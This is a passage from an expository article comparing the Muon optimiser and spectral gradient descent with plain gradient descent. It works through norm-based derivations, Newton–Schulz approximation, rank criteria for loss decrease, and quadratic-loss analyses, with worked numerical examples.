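# Muon and other spectral update rules compared with gradient descent: stability, loss decrease and what is learned

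## Gradient descent, spectral gradient descent and Muon

Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a neural network's weights during training to reduce its error. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 blog post, and several developers now use it to train very large language models. It belongs to a family of spectral update rules. Gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the error, and most of that movement is usually in the few directions where the slope is steepest. A spectral rule keeps the same directions but moves the weights an equal, or nearly equal, distance along each.

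Equalised steps can be compared with plain ones by how much they lower the error, the step size at which training becomes unstable, and what the network learns from the same data. The results depend a good deal on the setting. They also depend on the spectral rule, because the one most mathematicians analyse differs slightly from the one people run.

### Weights, gradients and singular values

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get Wx, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. With n inputs and m outputs, W has m rows and n columns, and each entry is the strength of the connection between one input and one output. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data.

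The gradient G is a matrix of the same shape as W. Each of its entries gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching weight rises. Gradient descent (GD) therefore goes the other way:

W ← W − ηG

The number η is the learning rate. In practice people compute G from a minibatch, a small random sample of the data, and call the rule stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many optimisers also add momentum by keeping a running total M ← μM + G and stepping along M instead of G. With μ = 0.95, a gradient that stays constant builds up in M to 20 times its size, while components that keep changing sign largely cancel.

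To see what a spectral rule does, one has to take the gradient apart. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UΣVᵀ

The input directions v₁, v₂, … are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions u₁, u₂, …. The matrix maps each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. The factors σᵢ are the singular values, and together they form the matrix's spectrum. In a gradient, a large σ₁ means the loss changes quickly as the layer's mapping from v₁ to u₁ changes.

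The Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms measure the size of a matrix by combining its singular values in different ways. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (equivalently, of the squares of all the matrix entries). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the nuclear norm is their sum. For the matrix diag(10, 1), whose singular values are 10 and 1, the three norms are about 10.05, 10 and 11.

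Several ratios describe how uneven a matrix's singular values are. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 10 for a matrix with singular values 10 and 1. For the same matrix, the stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, 101/100 = 1.01. The nuclear rank is the squared nuclear norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm, 121/101 or about 1.2. Stable rank and nuclear rank both range from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, to the number of nonzero singular values, when those are all equal. For diag(1, 1), both are 2.

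The spectral rules are based on the polar factor of G, UVᵀ, which keeps the singular vectors of G and sets every nonzero singular value to one. For example, the polar factor of diag(10, 1) is diag(1, 1).

### Two rules from one problem

GD and its spectral counterpart look like unrelated recipes, but both solve the same small problem. Suppose we add a step D to the weights. For small D the loss changes by about ⟨G, D⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. This linear estimate has no minimum, since a longer step always promises a bigger fall, and it is only trustworthy close to the current weights. So we add a penalty on the size of the step, and choose D to minimise

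⟨G, D⟩ + (size of D)² / 2η

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, use this problem to sort optimisers by the norm that measures the size of D.

With the Frobenius norm, the penalty splits into one term per weight, so each weight's update can be found separately by minimising gd + d²/(2η), where g and d are that weight's entries in the gradient G and the update D. The minimum is at d = −ηg for every weight, so D = −ηG, which is gradient descent.

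With the spectral norm the penalty depends only on the largest singular value of the step. Fix that largest value at s. The linear term is the sum over i of σᵢ times uᵢᵀDvᵢ, and none of the numbers uᵢᵀDvᵢ can fall below −s, because D stretches no vector by more than s. The best choice puts all of them at −s, and the step D = −sUVᵀ does so. Writing N for the nuclear norm of G, we are left with minimising −sN + s²/2η, which gives s = ηN. The rule is

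W ← W − ηN·UVᵀ

This is spectral gradient descent (SpecGD). *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) uses the same form.

The step has the same size along every singular direction because the squared spectral norm depends only on the largest movement. Once a step has moved a distance s along one singular direction, moving up to s along the others adds nothing to the penalty, and each of those moves lowers the linearised loss at least a little. The minimiser therefore moves the full distance s along all of them. Under the Frobenius norm, extra movement along any direction increases the penalty, so the minimiser moves less along directions where the slope is smaller.

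For G = diag(10, 1) and η = 0.1, the GD step is diag(−1, −0.1), which is 10 times as large in the first direction as in the second. The nuclear norm of G is 11, so the SpecGD step is diag(−1.1, −1.1), which is equally large in both directions.

GD and SpecGD take the same step when the gradient has only one nonzero singular value. If G = σuvᵀ, then its nuclear norm is σ and its polar factor is uvᵀ, so the SpecGD step −ησuvᵀ is the GD step. The gradient of an ordinary layer on a single training input has rank one because it is the product of one error vector and one input vector. The gradient of a layer with a single output also has rank at most one, because the weight matrix has a single row. The two rules can therefore differ only when the gradient combines several inputs and several outputs.

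A nearly rank-one gradient such as diag(10, 0.001) gives almost the same GD step as diag(10, 0), but its polar factor is diag(1, 1), so SpecGD moves as far along the weak direction as along the strong one. Whether this helps depends on what the weak direction represents, which could be a rare but real pattern in the data or just sampling noise.

The derivation leaves the choice of norm open. The penalty approximates the curvature of the loss, which the linear estimate leaves out. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights, describes this curvature exactly, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the largest curvature in any direction. The Hessian of a large network is far too big to store, so the penalty uses a norm as a simpler substitute. The better rule for a given problem is the one whose norm fits the curvature better.

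### Muon, line by line

Muon applies the spectral idea to the momentum rather than to the raw gradient, and it replaces the exact polar factor by an approximation. For one weight matrix W, the version in the documentation of the software library PyTorch, PyTorch's *Muon*, runs as follows with its default settings:

1. Compute the gradient G on a minibatch.
2. Update the momentum: M ← μM + G, with μ = 0.95.
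3. Look slightly ahead (Nesterov momentum): M′ = G + μM.
4. Divide M′ by its Frobenius norm, with 10⁻⁷ added to the norm to avoid a division by zero, and call the result X. No singular value of X now exceeds 1.
5. Five times over, replace X by aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with (a, b, c) = (3.4445, −4.7750, 2.0315).
6. Shrink the weights a little: W ← (1 − ηλ)W, with λ = 0.1. This is weight decay.
7. Take the step: W ← W − ηκX, where κ is a correction for the shape of the matrix, the square root of rows/columns or 1, whichever is larger.

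Line 5 is the Newton–Schulz iteration. It contains nothing but matrix multiplications and additions, which graphics processors do very fast, whereas an exact singular value decomposition is slow on them. Why does it approach the polar factor? If X = UΣVᵀ, then (XXᵀ)X = UΣ³Vᵀ, because the inner factors VᵀV and UᵀU cancel, and in the same way (XXᵀ)²X = UΣ⁵Vᵀ. So the singular directions stay put and each singular value s goes, independently of the others, to

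q(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

The coefficients make q lift small values quickly and hold large ones near 1. Dividing diag(10, 1) by its Frobenius norm gives singular values of 0.995 and 0.100, and five rounds of q then act on them like this:

| Round | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
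| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The tenfold gap between the two directions has closed, with the weak one finishing slightly ahead, but neither value has settled at 1. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that q maps 1 to 0.7010 and is not monotone, so a larger singular value can end up below a smaller one. With the textbook coefficients (15/8, −5/4, 3/8), the polynomial maps 1 to 1 and is monotone, but it multiplies small values by only about 1.9 per round, compared with 3.4 for the tuned coefficients. This difference matters for directions far weaker than the one in the example. The tuned coefficients never reverse a direction, because q(s) = s(3.4445 − 4.7750s² + 2.0315s⁴) and the factor in parentheses is positive for every s.

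The procedure adds computation to each step. For an m × n matrix with m the smaller side, *MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2025) counts about 2mn arithmetic operations per step for SGD with momentum and 4mn for Adam, while K Newton–Schulz rounds add 2K(2nm² + m³). For a square matrix of side 1,024 and K = 5, the Muon update therefore takes about 15,000 times as many operations as the SGD update. The effect on total training time is much smaller, because computing the gradient takes far more operations than either the SGD or the Adam update. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical post on speeding up the iteration, estimates that Newton–Schulz takes between 2% and 17% of total training time, depending on the set-up.

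Muon applies only to matrices, and people normally use it only for those in a network's hidden layers. Adam, or its weight-decay variant AdamW, updates the bias vectors, the embedding table that turns pieces of text into vectors, and usually the output layer. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second. All weights therefore move by broadly similar amounts whatever the size of their gradients. Without the averaging, the update depends only on the sign of each gradient entry.

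Adam also equalises, but over the entries of the matrix rather than its singular directions. The difference is easy to miss on a diagonal example but clear for the 2 × 2 gradient with rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), whose singular values are again 10 and 1. Its polar factor is diag(1, 1), which treats both directions alike. Its matrix of signs is all ones and has singular values 2 and 0, so the weak direction vanishes. Evidence that Muon outperforms Adam is therefore not evidence that it outperforms GD, or vice versa.

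Real training runs use Muon for the hidden matrices and Adam for the other parameters. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this combination is still, at least formally, steepest descent under a single norm over all parameters. That norm is the maximum of the hidden matrices' spectral norms and a weighted norm of the other parameters, though Adam's part of it changes at every step.

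Theory has mostly dealt with simpler algorithms than the seven lines above. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier convergence proofs usually assume an exact polar factor or the textbook coefficients, and many leave out weight decay. Their proof covers both the tuned coefficients and weight decay. A theorem about SpecGD is good evidence about the core of Muon, but it does not automatically hold for Muon itself, because momentum, approximation of the polar factor and weight decay can each change the outcome.

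### Fixed-size and gradient-scaled steps

The SpecGD rule derived above contains the factor N, the nuclear norm of the gradient, but Muon does not. Papers do not always specify which of these two forms of the spectral step they use.

The form with N is the gradient-scaled step. The fixed-size step, W ← W − ηUVᵀ, leaves N out. It minimises ⟨G, D⟩ over all steps D whose spectral norm is at most η, so a hard limit replaces the penalty. Khaled and colleagues call this the trust-region formulation, and Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, call the resulting rule normalised. The two steps have the same direction but different lengths. Crawshaw and colleagues give the norm as η for the fixed-size step and η times the dual norm (here, the nuclear norm) for the gradient-scaled step. They also note that practical work on Muon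 had used only the normalised version for weight matrices.

The next table follows the gradient diag(10, 1) at η = 0.1, and then the same gradient after it has shrunk tenfold.

| Rule | Step for diag(10, 1) | Step for diag(1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GD | diag(−1, −0.1) | diag(−0.1, −0.01) |
| SpecGD, gradient-scaled | diag(−1.1, −1.1) | diag(−0.11, −0.11) |
| SpecGD, fixed-size | diag(−0.1, −0.1) | diag(−0.1, −0.1) |

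GD and gradient-scaled SpecGD take smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, while fixed-size SpecGD keeps taking steps of the same size. On the one-variable loss w²/2, starting from w = 0.05 with η = 0.1, fixed-size SpecGD alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever, while GD shrinks w by a tenth at every step. To settle into a minimum, a fixed-size rule needs a learning rate that decreases over time, which training schedules provide anyway. An advantage of fixed-size steps is that they don't depend on the gradient's scale. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes GD's steps 100 times longer but doesn't change fixed-size steps, and under a fixed-size rule a layer with tiny gradients moves as far as a layer with huge ones.

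The same learning rate η therefore produces steps of different sizes under GD and Muon. A GD step has Frobenius norm η times that of the gradient, while a fixed-size spectral step with r nonzero singular values has Frobenius norm η√r, regardless of the gradient's norm. For a full-rank square matrix of side 1,024 and η = 0.02, the spectral step has norm 0.64. If the gradient's Frobenius norm is 0.5, the GD step has norm 0.01, which is 64 times smaller. *Mousse* (2026) notes more generally that Muon's update can be much larger than SGD's in total while the movement along any single direction stays bounded.

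The same learning rate can give different step sizes in two versions of Muon. PyTorch offers the option of replacing the shape correction in line 7 with one that the company Moonshot devised so that learning rates tuned for AdamW also work for Muon. This version multiplies the learning rate by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. For the 1,024-square matrix, that factor is 6.4, while the default correction is 1.

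There is also no neutral way to make the steps equal in size. For the earlier gradient diag(10, 1), if both steps have spectral norm 1, GD lowers the linearised loss by 10.1 and SpecGD by 11. If both have Frobenius norm 1, GD lowers it by 10.05 and SpecGD by only about 7.8. The choice of norm determines which rule does better here, even before curvature is considered. We therefore learn very little from an experiment that runs both rules at one shared learning rate. A useful experiment tunes each rule's learning rate separately, or states which measure of step size it holds equal and why.

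### Where the rules come from

Carlson, Cevher and Carin applied spectral descent to neural networks about a decade before Muon, in *Stochastic Spectral Descent for Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2015). They trained a two-layer probabilistic model with M visible and J hidden binary units. Even estimating this model's gradient takes a lot of computation, so it helps to make as much progress as possible with each estimate. They proved that the loss after a step is at most its linear estimate plus MJ/2 times the squared spectral norm of the step, so their use of the spectral norm followed from the mathematics of the model. Minimising this bound gives gradient-scaled SpecGD with a learning rate of 1/MJ. That rate proved slow, and they used 1/√(MJ) instead. On simulated data with 100 visible and 25 hidden units, their method levelled off after about a tenth of the iterations that SGD needed,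 and larger SGD steps were unstable.

Their algorithm computed a full singular value decomposition at every step, which was practical only because the gradients themselves took so long to compute. *Preconditioned Spectral Descent for Deep Learning*, a follow-up by Carlson, Collins and colleagues, extended the approach to ordinary feedforward networks, whose gradients are quick to compute. It used a randomised decomposition that finds only the leading directions, and combined the spectral step with a separate scaling of each weight, much like Adam's.

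Bernstein and Newhouse derived the same rule in a different way in 2024. They took three optimisers, Adam, Shampoo and Prodigy, which their inventors had justified by convex or second-order theory, and showed that each is steepest descent under some norm when its running averages are switched off. For Shampoo, which multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrix roots built from past gradients, the norm is the spectral norm and the step is the polar factor. Jordan and colleagues' post followed later that year. Muon dropped the nuclear-norm factor from Carlson's method, added momentum before the polar factor, and replaced the decomposition with five Newton–Schulz iterations, which reduced the computation enough to make the spectral step practical for large networks.

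## One step on a single layer: which rule lowers the loss more

To see which norm fits the curvature better, it helps to start with a loss whose curvature we know exactly. Davis and Drusvyatskiy take a single weight matrix W with fixed inputs. The inputs for n training examples form the columns of a matrix A. Inside a deep network these columns are activations, the outputs of the previous layer after its nonlinearity. The desired outputs form the columns of Y, and the loss is least squares:

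L(W) = ‖WA − Y‖² / 2n

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Because this loss is quadratic, its expansion around the current weights stops after the second term:

L(W + D) = L(W) + ⟨G, D⟩ + ‖DA‖² / 2n

The last term is the curvature. Each rule replaces it with an upper bound that depends only on the size of D, because finding the best step with the exact term would require inverting a large matrix built from A.

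### Two bounds and two guarantees

Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … be the singular values of A, and define a peak curvature P and a total curvature T:

P = a₁² / n  T = (a₁² + a₂² + …) / n

We can bound ‖DA‖²/n in two ways. A multiplies each row of D and stretches no vector by more than a factor of a₁, which gives the Frobenius bound, P‖D‖². D multiplies each column of A and stretches no vector by more than a factor of its spectral norm s, which gives the spectral bound, Ts². The Frobenius bound is exact when D acts only on the strongest input direction, and the spectral bound is exact when D stretches every input direction equally.

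Putting the bounds into the expansion gives the two minimisation problems that produced GD and SpecGD earlier, now with learning rates of 1/P for GD and 1/T for SpecGD. F is the Frobenius norm of the gradient and N is its nuclear norm.

| Rule | Step | Guaranteed fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| GD | −G/P | F²/2P |
| SpecGD | −(N/T)UVᵀ | N²/2T |

The factor of one half appears in both rows because the curvature term cancels at most half of the loss decrease from the linear term. That linear decrease is F²/P for GD and N²/T for SpecGD.

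SpecGD therefore guarantees a larger decrease in loss than gradient descent when the nuclear rank of the gradient, N²/F², is larger than the stable rank of the activations, T/P. Dividing the nuclear rank by the stable rank gives the ratio of the two guaranteed decreases, so with a nuclear rank of 50 and a stable rank of 2, SpecGD's is 25 times as large.

P is the sharpness of this loss, and T is the sum of the curvatures along all the input directions. GD's steps must be small enough for the steepest direction. SpecGD moves equally far in every direction, so its steps must be small enough for all the directions combined, which makes little difference if one direction accounts for most of the total curvature. *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics* (2026) gives the exact constant for the spectral norm, which in a layer with m outputs is the sum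 of the m largest curvatures. This sum equals T unless the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, in which case the criterion is somewhat stricter for SpecGD than necessary.

A gradient with singular values 3, 2 and 1 has nuclear norm 6 and squared Frobenius norm 14, so its nuclear rank is 36/14, or about 2.57. Suppose there are three training examples and the activations have singular values 10, 1 and 1. Their stable rank is 102/100 = 1.02, and SpecGD has the better guarantee, 0.53 against 0.21 for GD. If the activations instead have singular values 1, 1 and 1, their stable rank is 3 and GD has the better guarantee, 21 against 18 for SpecGD.

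GD lowers the loss more with the even activations because the curvature is the same in every direction. The GD step therefore goes straight to the minimum, moving the weights by 9, 6 and 3 along the three singular directions. SpecGD moves them by 6 along each, so it stops short in the strongest direction and overshoots in the weakest.

### From guarantees to actual losses

SpecGD can have the better guarantee and still lower the loss less, because GD might do better than its own guarantee. But the curvature term is never negative, so a GD step of −G/P cannot lower the loss by more than its linear term, F²/P, which is twice GD's guarantee. SpecGD lowers the loss by at least N²/2T. If the nuclear rank is at least twice the stable rank, this is at least F²/P, so SpecGD ends the step with a loss no higher than GD's. If the nuclear rank is between one and two times the stable rank, either rule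 may lower the loss more.

The uneven activations above meet this stricter condition, since 2.57 is more than twice 1.02. SpecGD lowers the loss by exactly 0.53, while GD lowers it by 0.28 to 0.40, depending on how the gradient's singular directions line up with those of the activations.

This argument assumes that GD uses a learning rate of 1/P. The bound makes that a natural choice, but on a quadratic loss GD is stable up to 2/P. Near 2/P, GD's best-case loss decrease doubles again, and SpecGD is certain to lower the loss more only once the nuclear rank reaches four times the stable rank. In the same example, if the gradient's weakest direction coincides with the activations' strongest one, GD at just under 2/P lowers the loss by 0.77, more than SpecGD does. *From SGD to Muon* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the criterion by saying that spectral updates outperform gradient descent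 above the threshold. *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Smoothed Matrix-Polar Spectral Gradient Flows* (2026) obtains an if-and-only-if condition, but for the instantaneous rate of descent along a smoothed polar factor, with the time scales of the two rules calibrated to each other.

### Why ReLU activations have low stable rank

The criterion would matter little if activations usually had a high stable rank. For example, the activations of a 1,000-neuron layer could in principle have a stable rank of 1,000, which the nuclear rank of the layer's gradient could never exceed.

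The common nonlinearity ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps the stable rank far lower. If the input to each ReLU neuron is a standard Gaussian number, its output has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and mean square 1/2. The layer's activation vectors therefore share a large mean vector, whose squared length is 1/π of their average squared length. The peak curvature P is at least the squared length of the mean vector, and the total T is the average squared length, so the stable rank T/P is at most about π.

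The layer's width does not appear in this bound. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove it for Gaussian inputs and any fixed first-layer weights, up to a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. For deeper layers, they prove it when the weights just before the ReLU are random, as they are at the start of training. For trained deep layers, they prove it only for the activation t², with a constant that grows doubly exponentially with depth, although they never saw such growth in their experiments.

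Other activations give somewhat larger ratios of mean square to squared mean. For inputs of unit variance, *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) lists 5.34 for GELU, 6 for squared ReLU and 8.33 for SiLU. The ratios for GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, change with the scale of the input, so those two numbers describe a typical case and do not bound the stable rank in general. An activation with mean zero, such as tanh on symmetric inputs, has no offset, so this argument gives no bound for it.

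The dominant direction may be unrelated to the task. The offset is nearly the same for every example, so it cannot help distinguish them, but it determines the sharpness and therefore GD's learning rate. SpecGD's step size must also account for the offset, but its update is just as large in all the other directions.

### How long the gradient stays spread out

Low stable rank is only half of the criterion. The gradient also needs a high nuclear rank, and at the start of training it may not have one. Suppose some weight matrix W* fits the data perfectly, so that Y = W*A. The gradient is then

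G = (W − W*)B, with B = AAᵀ/n

At W = 0 this is −W*B, which inherits the large offset direction in B. Davis and Drusvyatskiy show that its nuclear rank stays below a constant however wide the layer is, provided W* does not cancel the offset.

GD itself soon changes this. In an example with 100 input directions, one has curvature 100, the other 99 have curvature 1, and W* is the identity matrix. The stable rank of the activations is 199/100 = 1.99. The gradient at W = 0 has one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1, so its nuclear rank is 3.9. After one GD step with learning rate 1/101, all 100 singular values equal 100/101, so the nuclear rank is 100.

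The remaining loss is 48.5. The next SpecGD step is guaranteed to remove at least 24.6 of it and the next GD step only 0.49, so the ratio of the two guarantees has risen from about 2 to about 50. GD has no more loss to remove along the steep direction, but its learning rate must still be small enough for that direction.

I chose

 the learning rate 1/101 so that one step would flatten the spectrum completely. At a more ordinary rate, such as half of 1/P, the steep component halves at each step, and it takes about seven steps to come down from 100 to the level of the rest. The flat components meanwhile shrink by only half a percent per step. This is the mechanism behind the general theorem of Davis and Drusvyatskiy. For activations with one dominant direction whose curvature grows in proportion to the dimension d, the nuclear rank becomes proportional to d after roughly log d steps of GD and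 stays so for a number of steps proportional to d. GD needs on the order of d log d steps to reach a fixed relative accuracy, so the window covers a good part of the run. If one accepts a nuclear rank slightly below proportional to d, the window lengthens to the order of d log d as well.

The theorem follows the gradient along GD's path, so it describes the gain from switching to SpecGD for one step at some point in the window, which is not quite the same as the gain from using SpecGD throughout. It also assumes that W* has random Gaussian entries, so that there is something to learn in every direction. If W* had rank 5, the gradient from a zero start could never have a rank or nuclear rank above 5, and SpecGD's advantage would stop growing with the dimension.

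### ReLU features and SwiGLU features

Davis and Drusvyatskiy tested the criterion on least squares with random features. They passed 400 Gaussian inputs through a fixed random layer with 100 ReLU outputs, drew a 100 × 100 target matrix at random, and trained W from zero with each rule. The nuclear rank of the gradient stayed above the stable rank of the features in both runs, and SpecGD reduced the loss much faster than GD. They also restarted SpecGD from GD's current weights every 100 iterations, and it reduced the loss faster than GD from those points too, as the window result would suggest.

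They then changed only the features, this time using SwiGLU, a nonlinearity common in recent language models. SwiGLU multiplies the SiLU of one linear function of the input by a second linear function. With random weights, the second factor is positive about as often as negative, so the product has a mean close to zero. This removes the large offset, and the stable rank grows in proportion to the width. In this experiment, the nuclear rank fell below the stable rank during training, and GD reached a much lower loss than SpecGD in far fewer iterations.

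To my mind this reversal is better evidence for the criterion than the ReLU result.

The ReLU result alone could be explained by SpecGD simply being the better optimiser, but the winner changed along with the one quantity that the criterion singles out.

A four-layer network trained to learn the product of the first three coordinates of a 128-dimensional Gaussian input showed a milder version of the same pattern. SpecGD applied spectral steps only to the two inner weight matrices. With squared ReLU, it cut the loss much faster than GD early on, while the nuclear ranks were high. With SwiGLU, SpecGD had an early lead at a batch size of 512, where the stable ranks were moderate, but the two loss curves nearly coincided at 8,196, where the stable ranks were much higher. GD clearly beat SpecGD only in the single-layer problem.

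Random SwiGLU features are also a poor guide to trained ones, because training can move the features' mean away from zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy cite an ablation in which Muon still beat Adam on a transformer with gated layers of this kind.

### Measurements in a small language model

To check whether real training satisfies the criterion, Davis and Drusvyatskiy tracked both ranks while training modded-NanoGPT, a small open-source language model whose developers did much to popularise Muon. The model is a transformer, a network that alternates between attention blocks and MLP blocks. Attention blocks use query, key, value and output matrices to move information between tokens, the pieces of text the model reads. MLP blocks are two-matrix networks that process each token separately. Before each block, a normalisation step rescales every token's vector to a standard length.

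| Weight matrix | Stable rank of what it multiplies | Nuclear rank of its gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MLP matrices | Low throughout training | Large throughout training |
| Attention query, key and output | Low | Usually large |
| Attention value | Low | More modest |
| Embedding table | About 26 | From about 100 to about 400 |
| Output layer | Low | About 43 over the last 1,000 steps |

The stable rank of the MLP activations stayed far below its maximum possible value of 3,072. The criterion therefore favours SpecGD by a wide margin for the matrices inside the blocks, which fits the usual practice of training these matrices with Muon and the other weights with AdamW. The margin is much smaller for the output layer.

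The prediction seems to fit the embedding table less well. The table multiplies a matrix of token indicators, in which each column has a single 1 marking which token occurs. The stable rank of this matrix is exactly one divided by the frequency of the most common token, so a value of 26 means that this token makes up nearly 4% of the text. Dividing the gradient's nuclear rank by 26 gives a predicted advantage of about 4 early in training and 15 late. Davis and Drusvyatskiy call this advantage mild compared with the inner layers, although a factor of 15 does not look mild if the ratio is taken at face value. They report that Muon-style updates on the embedding table changed the training curves only slightly.

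Part of the explanation may be that the alternative in that run was AdamW, which the criterion does not cover, and part may be the choice of norm. An indicator column picks out one column of the embedding table, so the effect of a step on any token depends on the length of a single column. A norm that measures the longest column would fit this layer better than the spectral or Frobenius norm. The ratio seems more useful for ranking layers than for predicting the size of a speed-up.

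### Many layers at once

In a real network, all the weight matrices change together, and a change in one layer alters the activations that reach the next. Davis and Drusvyatskiy bound the resulting curvature by two sums over the layers. The first is the sum of the familiar terms ‖DA‖², where D is the layer's step and A its incoming activations. The second is the sum of the squared spectral norms of the steps, and it accounts for the interaction between layers.

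The interaction terms turn out not to alter the criterion. For one layer, let r be the nuclear rank of the gradient, q the gradient's own stable rank, s the stable rank of the activations, and c the size of the interaction term relative to the GD curvature constant. SpecGD has the better guarantee on that layer when

r ≥ (s + c) / (1 + c/q)

Since q is never larger than r, replacing q with r makes the condition stricter. Multiplying out then gives r + c ≥ s + c, which simplifies to r ≥ s as before. We can therefore compare the two rules one layer at a time, using spectral steps where the condition holds and GD steps elsewhere. The comparison gives no general reason to use spectral steps on the first layer, because raw inputs don't always have low stable rank.

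The constants in the proof do not depend on the network's width, but they grow exponentially with its depth. Even if every weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and the activation never amplifies its input, a 12-layer network multiplies the curvature bound by at least 2 × 3¹², or about a million. The guaranteed learning rates shrink by the same factor. Both rules share this constant, so it cancels in their ratio, but nobody trains with steps that small, and the higher-order terms that the analysis sets aside may matter at practical step sizes. Davis and Drusvyatskiy therefore present the criterion as a geometric heuristic, not as a recipe for setting hyperparameters.

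### From SpecGD to Muon and Adam

The SpecGD guarantee applies to the gradient-scaled step, which has length N/T here. A fixed-size step of length η lowers the loss by at least ηN − η²T/2. This bound equals the SpecGD guarantee only when η = N/T, and it falls to zero at η = 2N/T. As the gradient shrinks, a constant η will eventually exceed 2N/T. Momentum adds a further complication because its singular directions can differ from those of the current gradient.

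The criterion also doesn't settle whether Muon should beat Adam. For Adam's sign-like steps, the relevant curvature constant is the one for steps whose largest entry is limited. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* points out that the two ranks do not determine this constant. A layer can satisfy the criterion by a wide margin and still do better with sign steps than with spectral ones. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Ghaznavi and colleagues compare sign and spectral steps directly, layer by layer, in *The Geometry of Spectral Gradient Descent*. Their bound on the expected improvement also includes the noise from a finite batch, which the least-squares argument leaves out.

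Even for exact SpecGD and exact GD, the comparison covers only one step from the same weights. After that step, the two rules have different weights and gradients, and further progress may be harder for the rule that lowered the loss more. P and T are also worst-case constants, and a condition that uses the exact curvature along each step refines the criterion.

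## Many steps on a quadratic loss: when the spectral rule is faster and when it is slower

A quadratic loss is simple enough to replace the worst-case constants with the exact curvature and to follow both rules all the way to the minimum. Shulgin, Laing and colleagues (2026), in *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update*, do this for the loss

L(W) = ½ tr(EᵀHE), with E = W − W*

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. E is the error, the difference between the current weights and the best weights W*. H is a fixed symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues, all positive, are the curvatures of the loss. Up to a transpose, this is the least-squares loss of the previous section with H = AAᵀ/n, so H's largest eigenvalue is P and its eigenvalues sum to T. The gradient is G = HE. There is no momentum or minibatch noise.

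### Comparing directions by line search

If the weights move by −γD, the loss becomes

L(W − γD) = L(W) − γ⟨G, D⟩ + ½γ² tr(DᵀHD)

Call ⟨G, D⟩ the gain of the direction D and tr(DᵀHD) its curvature. Exact line search means choosing, at every step, the γ that lowers the loss most. Setting the derivative to zero gives γ = gain/curvature, and the loss then falls by

gain² / (2 × curvature)

This ratio doesn't depend on the length of D, because doubling D doubles the gain and quadruples the curvature. So neither rule has a learning rate to tune, and the fixed-size and gradient-scaled forms of SpecGD become the same algorithm.

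Let cᵢ = uᵢᵀHuᵢ be the curvature along the gradient's i-th output direction. As before, F and N are the gradient's Frobenius and nuclear norms.

| Rule | Gain | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| GD | F² | σ₁²c₁ + σ₂²c₂ + … |
| SpecGD | N | c₁ + c₂ + … |

### Why one curvature number is not enough

Suppose all the cᵢ equal the same number c. GD then lowers the loss by F²/2c and SpecGD by N²/2cr, where r is the number of nonzero singular values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of r numbers is at most r times the sum of their squares, so N² ≤ rF². SpecGD therefore never lowers the loss more than GD, and matches it only when the gradient's nonzero singular values are all equal.

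The same inequality applies to guarantees on other losses, if the only thing known about the curvature is one upper bound per unit of Frobenius norm. Any case for the spectral direction has to use the fact that curvature differs between directions. (The rank criterion of the previous section does so by using P for one rule and T for the other.)

The table gives the fall in the loss for the gradient diag(10, 1) with three choices of H.

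| Curvature in the strong and weak directions | GD | SpecGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50.5 | 30.25 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 100 | 25.5 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the gradient's large direction is also the sharp one. GD weights each direction's curvature by σᵢ², so that direction contributes nearly all of the weighted total, 10,000 out of 10,001. SpecGD weights the two directions equally and does better. It is fairly natural for the large and sharp directions to coincide, because G = HE, so if the error is spread evenly, the gradient is largest where the curvature is largest.

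The last two rows have the same nuclear rank (1.2) and the same stable rank (1.01), so the rank criterion gives SpecGD the better guarantee in both. GD does better in the last row by a factor of more than 40 because line search allows it a step of γ = 0.505, about 50 times 1/P. That step works well once, but it overshoots in the sharp direction, where the gradient's magnitude grows from 1 to 49.5, so GD could not repeat it at a constant learning rate.

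### Equal curvature

When H is the identity matrix, the gradient equals the error, so GD reaches the minimum in one step, as it did earlier with the even activations. SpecGD's line search sets the step size to the mean of the error's nonzero singular values, and the update subtracts this mean from each of them.

If the error is diag(3, 1), the loss is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The mean of the singular values is 2, so SpecGD moves the error to diag(1, −1) and the loss falls to 1. Both singular values are now 1, so the second step subtracts 1 from each and brings the loss to zero. In general, the fraction of the loss left after a step is one minus the squared mean of the singular values divided by their mean square. For the first step here, that is 1 − 4/5 = 1/5.

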